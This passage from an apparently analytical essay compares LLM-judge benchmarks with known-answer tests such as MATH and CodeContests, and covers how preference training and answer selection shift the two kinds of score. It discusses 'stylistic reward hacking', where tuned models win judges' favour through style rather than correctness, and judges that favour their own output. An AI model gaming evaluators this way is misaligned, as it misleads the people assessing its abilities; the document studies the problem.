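| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.4 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 78.0 | 27.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 27.0 | 40.5 | 30.9 | 74.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.8 | 35.6 | 45.0 | 74.0 | 20.7 |
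| Qwen 1.5 110B | 21.9 | 43.6 | 34.4 | 67.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 14.5 | 37.5 | 35.0 | 81.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 14.4 | 36.6 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.9 | 25.6 | 33.1 | 65.5 | 8.6 |

WizardLM 8x22B ranks above Llama 3.1 405B on all three judge benchmarks, with a 17-point lead on Arena-Hard. But on CodeContests, WizardLM solved 10 of the 140 problems and Llama solved 38, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Llama was also ahead on MATH, but only by four problems out of 200, which is well within sampling error.

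A developer who chose between these two models by any of the judge scores would pick the one that solved about a quarter as many programming problems as the other. The agreement among the three judge benchmarks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all three used GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

### Correlations across the ten models

The next table gives the Spearman correlations calculated from these ten rows.

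| | MATH | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| MT-Bench | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| MATH | | 0.16 |

The judge rankings follow MATH moderately well and CodeContests hardly at all. Excluding tied pairs, Arena-Hard and MATH order 8 of 44 model pairs differently, and Arena-Hard and CodeContests order 17 of 43 differently.

MATH and CodeContests disagree on 20 of 44 pairs of models, slightly more often than Arena-Hard and CodeContests do. Mathematics and competitive programming are different skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. Tests with known answers can therefore produce different rankings, and there may be no single true order for judges to depart from.

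The judge benchmarks do not all agree either. On these models, the correlation is 0.85 between Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval but only 0.34 between AlpacaEval and MT-Bench.

### How much weight the figures can bear

These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only ten models. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.70, and from about −0.4 to 0.8 for the correlation of 0.30. Of the seven correlations in the table, only the one between Arena-Hard and MATH differs significantly from zero.

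The correlation between the MATH and Arena-Hard rankings depends heavily on one model. Qwen 2 72B came second on MATH and eighth on Arena-Hard, and it accounts for six of the eight pairs of models that the two rankings order differently. Without it, the correlation rises from 0.70 to 0.96. For the other nine models, Arena-Hard's judge, which had no answer key, produced almost the same order as MATH's check of final answers.

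Qwen 2's low Arena-Hard score may even be fair. Many Arena-Hard prompts involve programming, and Qwen 2 solved only five CodeContests problems.

By contrast, leaving out Qwen 2 lowers the correlation between Arena-Hard and CodeContests to 0.19. A single odd model therefore does not explain this disagreement, although something odd in the CodeContests scores still could.

There are some signs that the ranking of models on code depends on which test is used. Qwen 1.5 72B solved 21 CodeContests problems, while its successor, Qwen 2 72B, solved five. Llama 3.1 405B solved more than twice as many CodeContests problems as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 12.1%. White and colleagues found the opposite order on the coding part of LiveBench, where Claude scored 60.8% and Llama 43.8%. GPT-4o falls between the two on both tests, so the order of all three is reversed. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested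 them on HumanEval, the three models scored within 1.2 points of one another.

All these scores come from running code on tests. They could differ because of the kind of problem, the prompt, the program that extracts the code, or the faulty tests in CodeContests. Whatever the cause, the CodeContests column is not a general measure of programming ability, so a judge benchmark that disagrees with it could still be right about which model programs better.

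The MATH scores are uncertain too. Another table in the Archon paper, also based on 200 problems, gives Llama 3.1 405B 83.5% instead of 78.0%, and GPT-4o 84.5% instead of 82.0%. With the higher figures, the correlation between Arena-Hard and MATH barely changes, to 0.72, but the correlation between MATH and CodeContests doubles from 0.16 to 0.32.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also changed two of the judge benchmarks, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. They use Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the baseline for both, so it has no score on either. Their MT-Bench score is a win rate against Claude rather than the usual average mark out of ten.

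The stronger baseline probably made little difference to the Arena-Hard ranking. The paper also reports three models' win rates against a GPT-4 baseline, which were 80.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 80.3% for GPT-4o and 64.1% for Llama 3.1 405B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these figures imply win rates against Claude of 49% for GPT-4o and 30% for Llama. The measured rates were 48.1% and 28.4%. Including Claude, with a win rate of 50% against itself, brings the comparison to eleven models and gives Arena-Hard a correlation of 0.77 with MATH and 0.29 with CodeContests.

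### Eight leading models, or several dozen

Feuer and colleagues reached a much more general conclusion from even fewer models, comparing the scores of eight leading models on four leaderboards. Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena record preferences, while LiveBench and HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford, mostly check answers against known ones. The correlations in the table are Pearson, not Spearman, and the intervals are rough calculations from the number of models.

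| Leaderboards | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 | −0.30 to 0.89 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

The pattern is consistent with two families of benchmarks, with agreement mainly within each family. Feuer and colleagues conclude that preference benchmarks do not track the established ones. But with only eight models, the correlation of 0.51 between LiveBench and Arena-Hard could reflect anything from no relationship to a very close one.

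Feuer and colleagues also cite BenchBench, which scores benchmarks by how well they agree with a chosen group of others. When the group consists of tests with known answers, the best benchmark of any kind scores 2.2 and the best preference benchmark scores 0.69. When the group consists of preference benchmarks, the best overall score is 1.8 and the best test with known answers scores 1.4. So at least one test with known answers agrees fairly well with the preference benchmarks, although no preference benchmark agrees well with the tests with known answers. They accept that agreement scores cannot show which group deserves more trust.

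White and colleagues made the same comparison and found much closer agreement. LiveBench's correlation was 0.88 with Arena-Hard and 0.91 with Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.51 and 0.65 in the study of eight models.

The choice of models probably explains most of the difference. White and colleagues tested 40 models, with half a billion to 405 billion parameters, and compared those that also appeared on the other leaderboard. Models this unequal are easy to rank, which raises the correlation.

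White and colleagues report that LiveBench's mathematics and coding scores correlate across all 40 models. Among the top 15, however, the Spearman correlation is only 0.28. In that group, o1-mini is third in mathematics and tenth in coding, while the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is eighth in mathematics and first in coding. Neither score involves a judge, so a correlation of 0.3 or 0.5 between a judge's ranking of the best models and a coding test does not necessarily mean that the judge ranked them badly.

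A correlation of 0.88 also allows large exceptions. Two versions of GPT-4 Turbo did substantially better on Arena-Hard than their LiveBench scores would predict. White and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which was itself GPT-4. They also suggest that people like the style of the Gemini 1.5 models, which did better on Chatbot Arena than on LiveBench. Both explanations are plausible, but the benchmarks differ in their questions as well as their scoring. LiveBench includes tasks such as correcting typos and unscrambling film plots, which have little in common with what people ask on Chatbot Arena.

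Replacing some of LiveBench's questions with new ones of the same kind hardly affects its ranking. After each of the first two monthly updates, the rank correlation with the previous version was above 0.997, partly because an update replaces only about a sixth of the questions. LiveBench has since grown, and *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, analyses 58 models on 21 of its data sets. A sample of 58 models would give a far more precise correlation than a sample of eight.

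Feuer and colleagues replaced the Arena-Hard prompts with questions from non-technical Reddit forums, such as AskHistorians, and the ranking changed little. They take this as a sign that a judge's scores depend only modestly on the subject.

If that held generally, the scoring would explain most of the difference between the two kinds of ranking. However, most of their models were versions of Llama 3 8B with different final training. These models start from the same knowledge and probably differ mainly in how they write and follow instructions, which would show up in any subject. Li and colleagues tested a more varied group of models and found that the choice of prompts strongly affected how well Arena-Hard agreed with Chatbot Arena.

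### Known answers that predict people's votes

The best evidence that the choice of questions matters comes from Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *MixEval*. They wanted a benchmark with known answers whose questions resembled what people really ask. They trained a model to find user queries in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used it to collect two million. For each query in a sample, a program picked the most similar question from a pool of 18 existing benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH and HumanEval. For example, it might match a casual question about history to a trivia question.

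MixEval has 4,000 questions, and its harder subset, MixEval-Hard, has 1,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo helps score the responses by extracting a model's choice or comparing its answer with the known one, but it does not judge which of two answers is better.

MixEval's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with Chatbot Arena's, and MixEval-Hard's had 0.96. These correlations are as high as those that developers of judge-based benchmarks advertise, so scoring against known answers evidently doesn't prevent a benchmark from predicting people's votes.

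The separate benchmarks in the pool had much lower correlations with Chatbot Arena, including 0.50 for MATH and 0.28 for MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Of the 13 benchmarks on general subjects, ten had correlations above 0.5, but only one of the eight on specialised subjects did. MBPP seems to measure programming consistently, since its correlation with HumanEval, the other Python test, was 0.83, but people's votes also reflect things other than programming.

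Breadth explains only part of how well a benchmark correlates with Chatbot Arena. GSM8K contains only grade-school word problems, yet its correlation was 0.78, while BoolQ, whose yes-or-no questions come from Google searches, had a correlation of only 0.37. Ni and colleagues suggest that difficulty also matters.

As with LiveBench, a wide range of models could inflate these correlations, since MixEval covers models from GPT-4o to MPT-7B, a far weaker open model. But among the ten highest-scoring models that also have a Chatbot Arena rating, MixEval-Hard's correlation is still about 0.92, while the easier MixEval's is only about 0.50. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus all score about 88% on the easier version, so its scores barely separate the best models.

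The Archon paper also reports MixEval-Hard scores for its models. Across the ten models in the first table, MixEval-Hard has a correlation of 0.77 with Arena-Hard, 0.71 with MATH and 0.53 with CodeContests, so its closest match is a judge-based benchmark. The MixEval-Hard and Arena-Hard rankings mostly agree, except on WizardLM, one of the models a developer would most need to know about. Arena-Hard's judge scores it highly, but it ranks seventh on MixEval-Hard, 12 points behind Llama 3.1 405B.

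MixEval's success has limited bearing on mathematics and code. About two thirds of MixEval-Hard is trivia, multiple-choice exam questions and reading comprehension. Ni and colleagues also treat agreement with Chatbot Arena as the aim, so they do not test whether the voters chose correct solutions. Their results show that the wording and subject range of the questions behind a ranking can account for much of its disagreement with people, but not that a judge can replace an answer key for a hard integral.

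### Newer models

The comparisons so far use models from 2024 or earlier. The research group Epoch AI has published more recent evidence. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, and it has separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Lee compares two leading models from 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested the same two models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects.

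| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Index, overall | 166 | 164 |
| Capabilities Index, mathematics | 170 (a record) | below 170 |
| Capabilities Index, software engineering | 164 | 167 |
| Epoch's own work tasks, average | 65% | 65% |

The two models rank in opposite orders on mathematics and software engineering, as models from 2024 often do on MATH and CodeContests. GPT-6 leads narrowly on the overall index, and the two models tie on the work tasks.

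A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the successors to both of these, on work tasks. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the index, but when people at Epoch graded the work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead. None of the six models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

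People graded each piece of work by hand against a list of requirements. This method fits neither of the two kinds of scoring, because the graders could reward qualities that no program can check but were not simply choosing the answer they preferred. The tasks all come from one organisation, and another employer's tasks might produce a different gap.

According to Hong and colleagues, an index can miss such differences because benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models with particular benchmarks in mind. A model that is better at gathering context or handling a long, untidy assignment may therefore score hardly any higher on the index.

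This is a weakness of tests with known answers, but an LLM judge might not have found the gap either. In the same evaluation, models preferred their own output to better work by people, and a judge with that tendency would be a poor substitute for Epoch's human graders.

### What a verdict should measure

A low correlation between two scores is a fault only if they are supposed to measure the same thing. Zheng and colleagues, who created MT-Bench, held that preference scores and tests of ability cover different aspects of a model. On that view, WizardLM's high ratings from GPT-4 and its poor results in competitive programming are separate facts, and neither score needs correcting.

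Ni and colleagues go further and treat people's preferences as the better guide to overall quality. They argue that a site such as Chatbot Arena collects a wide variety of real questions, that models cannot have memorised the new ones that keep arriving, and that individual voters' errors cancel out over many votes. They also note that models are built largely to meet users' needs.

Collecting more votes cancels out only random errors. If most voters miss the same flaw in a proof, or are impressed by the same confident tone, more votes will make the result more precise but not more correct. This may matter little in casual conversation, but it matters a lot for a program that fails on rare inputs, since few voters will run the code.

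Tan and colleagues, who built JudgeBench, think a judge should apply its criteria in a strict order. It should first check whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is factually and logically correct, and only then whether people would like its style. If a question asks for the capital of Spain, the wrong answer "Barcelona" is better than the true statement "1+1=2" because it at least attempts the question. "Madrid" is better than both, even if the answer is dully written.

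Under this rule, the bare answer of 19 to the inequality problem ranks above the well-organised solution that ends in 20. That seems right for a user who wants the number, but less obviously right for a student who wants to learn the method and could easily spot a miscount at the end. A strict order is also awkward for long answers, which can contain dozens of claims, because one trivial slip would outweigh any advantage in clarity or usefulness. JudgeBench avoids this problem because each of its pairs has one answer marked right and one marked wrong.

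Even a judge that followed the rule perfectly would not always rank models by accuracy. In the earlier example of two models that solve 80% and 70% of the problems, the more accurate model would lose overall if it won fewer than about 42% of the prompts that both get right or both get wrong. To put correctness first in the ranking and not just in each verdict, a benchmark would have to count two correct answers as a tie or report accuracy separately.

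Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, raise the more basic question of whether judges' scores are reliable or valid, a distinction they borrow from the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result reflects the concept it is supposed to measure. Random errors make a score less reliable, while systematic ones, such as a judge's preference for longer answers, make it less valid.

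A high correlation with human scores is evidence of convergent validity only if the human scores are themselves valid. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that they often are, citing a review of twenty years of human evaluation of generated text that found no common practice and frequently vague definitions of what people were rating. When people are very unsure how to label something, the correlation between their labels and an automatic score can look better than it should.

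One example is SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings that researchers often use to test LLM judges. The original raters compared five summaries at once and scored each from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency. Later studies had LLM judges score one summary at a time, from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, or choose between two summaries. One study wrote its own definition of fluency for the judge, and another gave the judge no definition. A correlation between the judges' results and the human ratings doesn't show that both measure the same quality.

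The paper's main examples are summaries, data labelling and safety, where human opinion may be the best standard available. Mathematics and code often have a better one, and tests of judges, such as JudgeBench, use it.

Under the same framework, Arena-Hard's high correlation with Chatbot Arena is evidence that it measures what influences people's votes. Its low correlation with CodeContests is a problem only if someone uses the score to measure programming ability. This defence is weaker for version 2.0 than for the first version, which had a broad mix of prompts, because readers will naturally take a high score on the hard prompts in 2.0 to mean that a model is good at mathematics and code.

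Feuer and colleagues consider LLM judges unsuitable as the main measure of progress in the final stages of training, and propose SOS-Bench instead. It tests knowledge, instruction following and safety, which they treat as measures of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. They count one model as better aligned than another if it does better on all three.

Scoring with an answer key instead of a judge replaces one debatable choice with another. Feuer and colleagues argue correctly that a model cannot give true answers without the relevant knowledge, but a model with that knowledge can still give misleading ones. They acknowledge that the idea of a single better-aligned model is controversial. An answer key can settle whether an answer such as 19 is correct, but someone still has to decide how much a correct answer should count when the aim is to measure honesty or helpfulness.

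## What happens when a system is tuned for one kind of score

Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, settings, and which of several answers a system returns. Each choice favours whatever raises the score, and a judge gives higher scores for length and formatting as well as correctness.

In a simple model, selecting answers by one kind of score widens the gap between that score and another. Suppose a system writes ten answers to a prompt and returns the one a judge scores highest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Any other quality that follows a bell curve rises on average by 1.54 standard deviations times its correlation with the judge's score. If accuracy has a correlation of 0.3 and polish 0.7, accuracy rises by 0.46 standard deviations and polish by 1.08. A quality with a negative correlation gets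 worse. Training on a judge's preferences has a similar effect over thousands of prompts, and it changes the model itself.

### Fine-tuning on conversations

The two kinds of score can diverge even when no model is trained on a judge's verdicts. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared several versions of LLaMA-7B, each fine-tuned on a different set of texts.

| Version | Fine-tuning text (million tokens) | MMLU (% correct) | MT-Bench (1 to 10) |
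|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| Vicuna-7B, 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8 | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, about half the text | 184 | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B, all the text | 370 | 47.1 | 6.00 |

Training on all the text instead of the 3,000 conversations added nearly ten points on MMLU but hardly changed the judge's score on MT-Bench. A developer who watched only MT-Bench would have stopped early and missed that gain. Alpaca and the smallest Vicuna had about the same amount of fine-tuning text, yet Alpaca did better on MMLU and Vicuna did much better on MT-Bench.

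The 3,000 conversations did raise the score on one test with known answers, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The score rose from 0.22 to 0.32, as much as it did with the full set, so the small set taught the model more than style.

### Training on preferences

After this kind of fine-tuning, many developers add a second stage that trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l to the same prompt, it minimises this loss:

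−log logistic[ β · log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β · log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ]

Here π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

Feuer and colleagues applied DPO to three versions of Llama 3 8B, each fine-tuned on a different data set, using about 60,000 pairs. They then tested the models on SOS-Bench, their collection of tests with known answers, and on Arena-Hard-Auto. Each cell shows the score before and after DPO.

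| Fine-tuning data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The judge's score rose by 5 to 23 points in all three cases, while the knowledge score fell by one or two points. That drop is small but larger than the half-point margin of error on each score. The changes in instruction following are all within the margin of error. Safety improved clearly only for Magpie.

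Before and after DPO, the Tulu model led on knowledge, instruction following and safety but came last on Arena-Hard. A developer choosing among the three data sets by the judge's score would have rejected the one that did best on everything else.

These results provide little evidence about mathematics and code in particular, because MATH problems and the mathematics and coding parts of LiveBench make up only about 6% of the 22,550 questions in the knowledge score. More than half come from MMLU-Pro.

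Magpie with DPO was the tuned Llama model that ranked above GPT-4 in Feuer and colleagues' test of judging criteria. They call its way of answering "stylistic reward hacking". However, the 40.8 in the table is a win rate against the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so the judge in that run preferred GPT-4's answers overall. The 8B model's rank relative to GPT-4 may depend on the judge, its instructions or the version of GPT-4.

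Feuer and colleagues also compared five preference-training methods on the UltraChat model.

| Method | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 4.4 |
| ORPO | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 | 11.5 |
| KTO | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| R-DPO | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 13.6 |
| DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 | 13.8 |
| IPO | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 | 15.7 |

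(The two tables disagree on the UltraChat model's Arena-Hard score before preference training and on its safety score after DPO.)

The five methods rank in almost the reverse order on Arena-Hard and on knowledge, with a Spearman correlation of −0.9, but five methods are too few to rule out chance. ORPO is the exception to this trade-off, since it raised the judge's score by seven points without lowering the knowledge score, but it also had the worst safety score.

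### What happens to mathematics

Papers on preference training do not always report such side effects prominently. Of 19 published methods that Feuer and colleagues list, eight had only judge-based results in the main text. One of the eight, *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a simpler variant of DPO, reports tests with known answers in an appendix.

The appendix covers many preference-training methods, applied to Mistral and Llama 3 models. MMLU scores fell slightly. TruthfulQA scores rose, in some cases by more than 10%, and scores on two tests of common sense and basic science generally rose too. The clearest losses were on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where almost every method except ORPO reduced accuracy in at least one setting.

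*SimPO* offers several possible reasons, including unsuitable training data, poor settings and a mismatched chat template in the evaluation. The loss itself may also be a cause, because it depends only on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other. If training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected answer to a tenth, the loss falls even though the model is now less likely to write the preferred answer.

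This could be especially harmful in mathematics, where a right and a wrong solution may differ by a single token, as in 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5. Training that makes the wrong solution less likely can easily affect the right one too, because they share almost all their text. One remedy is to add a term to the loss that directly rewards giving the preferred answer a high probability, as in ordinary fine-tuning. ORPO has such a term, which may be why it preserved accuracy on GSM8K.

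The same term can lower a judge's score. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024), which combines components from more than ten preference-training methods, tested adding the term to a version of DPO that corrects for length. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 44.3% to 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but by only one point with Llama 3 70B. The final method omits the term, which is sensible if the goal is to raise AlpacaEval scores. But the study did not test mathematics or code, so it does not show whether omitting the term lowers scores on those tasks.

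The final method raised Llama 3 8B Instruct from 22.9% to 51.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, slightly above the GPT-4 Turbo baseline. This does not show that the 8B model had become as capable as GPT-4 Turbo. Longer answers do not explain the gain over ordinary DPO, because the final model's answers were about 13% shorter.

Some of the gain may be specific to the judge. The final method's win rate was 9.8 points higher than ordinary DPO's with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and 6.2 points higher with Llama 3 70B. Removing one component lowered the win rate by 1.1 points with GPT-4 Turbo but raised it by 0.7 with Llama 3 70B. Zhao and colleagues chose settings and components partly by their AlpacaEval scores, so the method may fit GPT-4 Turbo's preferences more closely than other judges'. Using a second judge is an easy way to check for this, though it will not reveal a preference that both judges share.

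### Letting a judge choose the answer

A judge can also influence a system without training the model, by choosing among several of its answers. Because the model stays fixed, this is a cleaner test of what the judge's preferences select for. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each trained specifically for judging. For each prompt, the judges compared ten answers in pairs or scored them one at a time. One answer came from greedy decoding and nine from random sampling.

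The researchers measured each judge's helpfulness as:

h = (judge − greedy) / (best possible − greedy)

Each term on the right is an average score. For example, if the greedy answers are correct on 60% of the problems, at least one of the ten answers is correct on 80%, and the judge's choices are correct on 64%, then h is 0.2. A negative value means the system would have scored higher by returning the greedy answer.

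The best of the ten judges scored 0.177 averaged over all the tasks, and four scored below zero. Choosing at random scored −0.193, because randomly sampled answers were worse than greedy ones. Even the weakest judge, at −0.149, did slightly better than chance.

The judges' effects differed widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. Nearly all the judges helped most with instruction following, somewhat less with mathematics, and mostly made code worse. Larger judges helped more with mathematics, but size made no difference for code. Compared with an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B prompted to judge, models of similar size trained specially as judges were better at choosing answers in instruction following and mathematics, but worse at choosing programs.

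Comparing AlpacaEval with IFEval helps separate a judge's preferences from correctness. Both tests measure how well a model follows instructions, but GPT-4 Turbo scores AlpacaEval and a program scores IFEval. On average, using the judges to choose answers improved AlpacaEval results under every selection method, but did not improve IFEval results under any of them. This would fit if the judges shared GPT-4 Turbo's preferences but were not good at identifying answers that followed the instructions. However, the tests also use different prompts, and some of IFEval's rules may be hard for a language model to check.

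In mathematics, pairwise choices helped on GSM8K and on the hardest MATH problems, but not on CHAMP, a smaller set of competition problems. Returning the most common final answer among the ten responses is much simpler and usually did at least as well on the first two. On MATH, only one judge, with 70 billion parameters, clearly beat this majority vote, and only when weaker models had written the responses.

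Zhou and colleagues also had judges write criticisms, which the original model used to revise its answer up to nine times. No judge's criticisms led to answers that were better on average than both the greedy answer and the judge's choice among ten samples. The researchers read more than 100 of the revisions and found that judges had praised wrong solutions for being easy to follow and objected to minor points of style in correct ones. Some of the resulting revisions turned a right answer into a wrong one.

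These judges date from 2024 or earlier. The best models of 2026 are far better at telling right answers from wrong ones on JudgeBench, so they would probably choose better too.

### Choosing and merging GPT-4o's answers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on the judge benchmarks and on tests with known answers, using ten samples from GPT-4o for each prompt. Some methods had a model choose among the samples, while others had it merge them into one new answer, sometimes after criticising or ranking them.

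| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MATH | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 44.2 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 82.1 | 17.9 |
| Choose by ranking | 47.6 | 49.7 | 45.5 | 77.3 | 17.9 |
| Choose with model-written tests | 46.8 | 49.3 | 41.2 | 78.9 | 24.0 |
| Merge | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 | 81.0 | 16.0 |
| Criticise, rank and merge | 60.0 | 62.8 | 56.2 | 87.0 | 18.5 |
| Test and merge | 56.5 | 61.4 | 51.6 | 84.3 | 25.4 |

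Merging alone raised the MT-Bench score by almost ten points but did not improve the CodeContests score, probably because a good point from one essay can be added to another, while combining parts of two programs often produces one that doesn't work. Adding criticism and ranking raised all three judge scores and the MATH score, but it raised the CodeContests score by less than one problem in 140.

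Choosing samples with model-written tests had the opposite effect, adding six points on CodeContests and losing seven on Arena-Hard. A model writes these tests as short statements about what a good answer should contain, not as programs, and a model then decides whether each sample satisfies them. For the travel post about Hawaii, one statement requires at least two cultural experiences specific to the islands. This method is therefore also a form of LLM judging. The gain on CodeContests suggests that a judge can help with code when it has specific points to check.

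Putting correctness first lowered the MATH score by three points as well as the Arena-Hard score, so the fall on Arena-Hard does not look like a trade-off for correctness. Choosing by ranking also lowered scores on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MATH. A random choice among ten samples should score about the same as a single sample, so these methods either chose worse than chance or differed from the single-sample run in some other way.

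The same experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly confirms the pattern. Choosing answers with model-written tests raised its CodeContests score from 12.5% to 22.0% and lowered its Arena-Hard score from 81.4% to 71.7%. But merging alone also raised Claude's CodeContests score, to 17.0%, so merging can help with code even though it did not help GPT-4o.

The last row of the GPT-4o table shows that a system can improve on both kinds of score at once. Testing the samples before merging them raised all five results and produced the highest CodeContests score of any combination. A developer who looked only at the judge benchmarks would still have chosen the combination of criticising, ranking and merging, which scored seven points lower on CodeContests.

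Saad-Falcon and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for the best combination of models and methods, using a fifth of each benchmark's questions to guide the search. For the judge benchmarks, it tended to select systems in which a mix of models criticized and merged answers over several rounds. For mathematics, the selected systems generated many answers and quickly narrowed them to one. For code, they repeatedly revised a single response. The best system tuned for Arena-Hard alone scored 92.5% on that benchmark, less than three points above the 89.8% scored by the best system tuned for all the benchmarks together.

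### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers can also train a model directly on correctness. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each response and rewards the model if the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests. A clear solution and an almost unreadable one earn the same reward if both are right, so the training does not directly improve or preserve the presentation that judges like.

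This training could raise or lower the score a judge gives a model. Suppose it fixes the model's answers on 20% of prompts and spoils them on 5%, and a judge picks the right answer 80% of the time when only one is right. These prompts make up a quarter of the total, and the new version's wins over the old one on them amount to 17% of all prompts. To reach 50% overall, the new version needs to win 44% of the rest, where both versions are right or both are wrong. A moderate loss of clarity could push it below that, even though it solves 15 percentage points more of the problems. On prompts that have no right answer, such as the travel post, the gain in accuracy would not help.

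Comparisons between separately developed models give only a rough indication of what tuning does. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers, and o1-preview was far better than GPT-4o at choosing the right answer on JudgeBench's mathematics and coding pairs. Yet on Arena-Hard, Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 81.7% for o1 and 80.6% for GPT-4o. Yorke's GPT-4.1 judge rated o3-mini, a later reasoning model, only about level with GPT-4.1 mini on mathematics and coding prompts. Both results are compatible with reasoning training improving accuracy much more than judge scores. But the models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI does not train its reasoning models on checkable answers alone.

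Training on one subject also does not guarantee a better score in that subject. Feuer and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to imitate solutions in mathematics or code. One version, trained on 400,000 mathematics examples, averaged 3.3% on the mathematics tests, compared with 13.8% for Meta's general-purpose version. Another, trained on 860,000 examples, scored 13.0% in mathematics but only 5.3% in coding, where Meta's version scored 18.3%. This fine-tuning used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so no program rewarded the models for correct answers.

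To isolate the effect of verifiable rewards, an evaluator would have to compare the same model before and after that one stage of training. A judge would compare the two versions' answers to open-ended prompts and to problems with known answers, and a program would also mark the answers to the problems. On problems that both versions got right, the evaluator could then see whether the presentation had changed, separately from any gain in accuracy.

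## Judges that are given the correct answer or a rubric

A language model can also check answers in place of a program. In this role, called answer-equivalence judging, it reads a question, a model's answer and the known answer, and decides only whether the two answers mean the same thing. It doesn't have to solve the problem, or pick a winner when two models are both right. Researchers often call it an LLM judge too, although its task differs from that of the judges in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto, which choose the better of two answers.

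### An answer that a rule rejects and a model accepts

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the known answer is (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞) and a model writes "all real numbers except −4".

A rule-based checker can usually parse the known answer, a union of two intervals. It then looks for a mathematical expression in the model's answer and may find only the number −4. A number does not equal a union of intervals, so the checker rejects the answer.

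A language model can compare what the two answers describe. The intervals contain every number except −4, and the English phrase describes the same set, so the answer is correct.

Luong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check 800 answers to olympiad problems in this way and compared its verdicts with human grades. It accepted 1 of 275 wrong answers and rejected 8 of 525 right ones. These errors lowered the measured accuracy from 65.6% to 64.8%.

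### Matching compared with multiple choice and unaided judging

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of scoring Qwen2.5 7B on the hardest MATH problems, which also exist in a multiple-choice version. They treated Math-Verify's verdicts on the model's written answers as correct. The table shows how well each method agreed with those verdicts. Scott's π corrects for chance agreement and has the same scale as Cohen's kappa.

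| Scoring method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, all options shown | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
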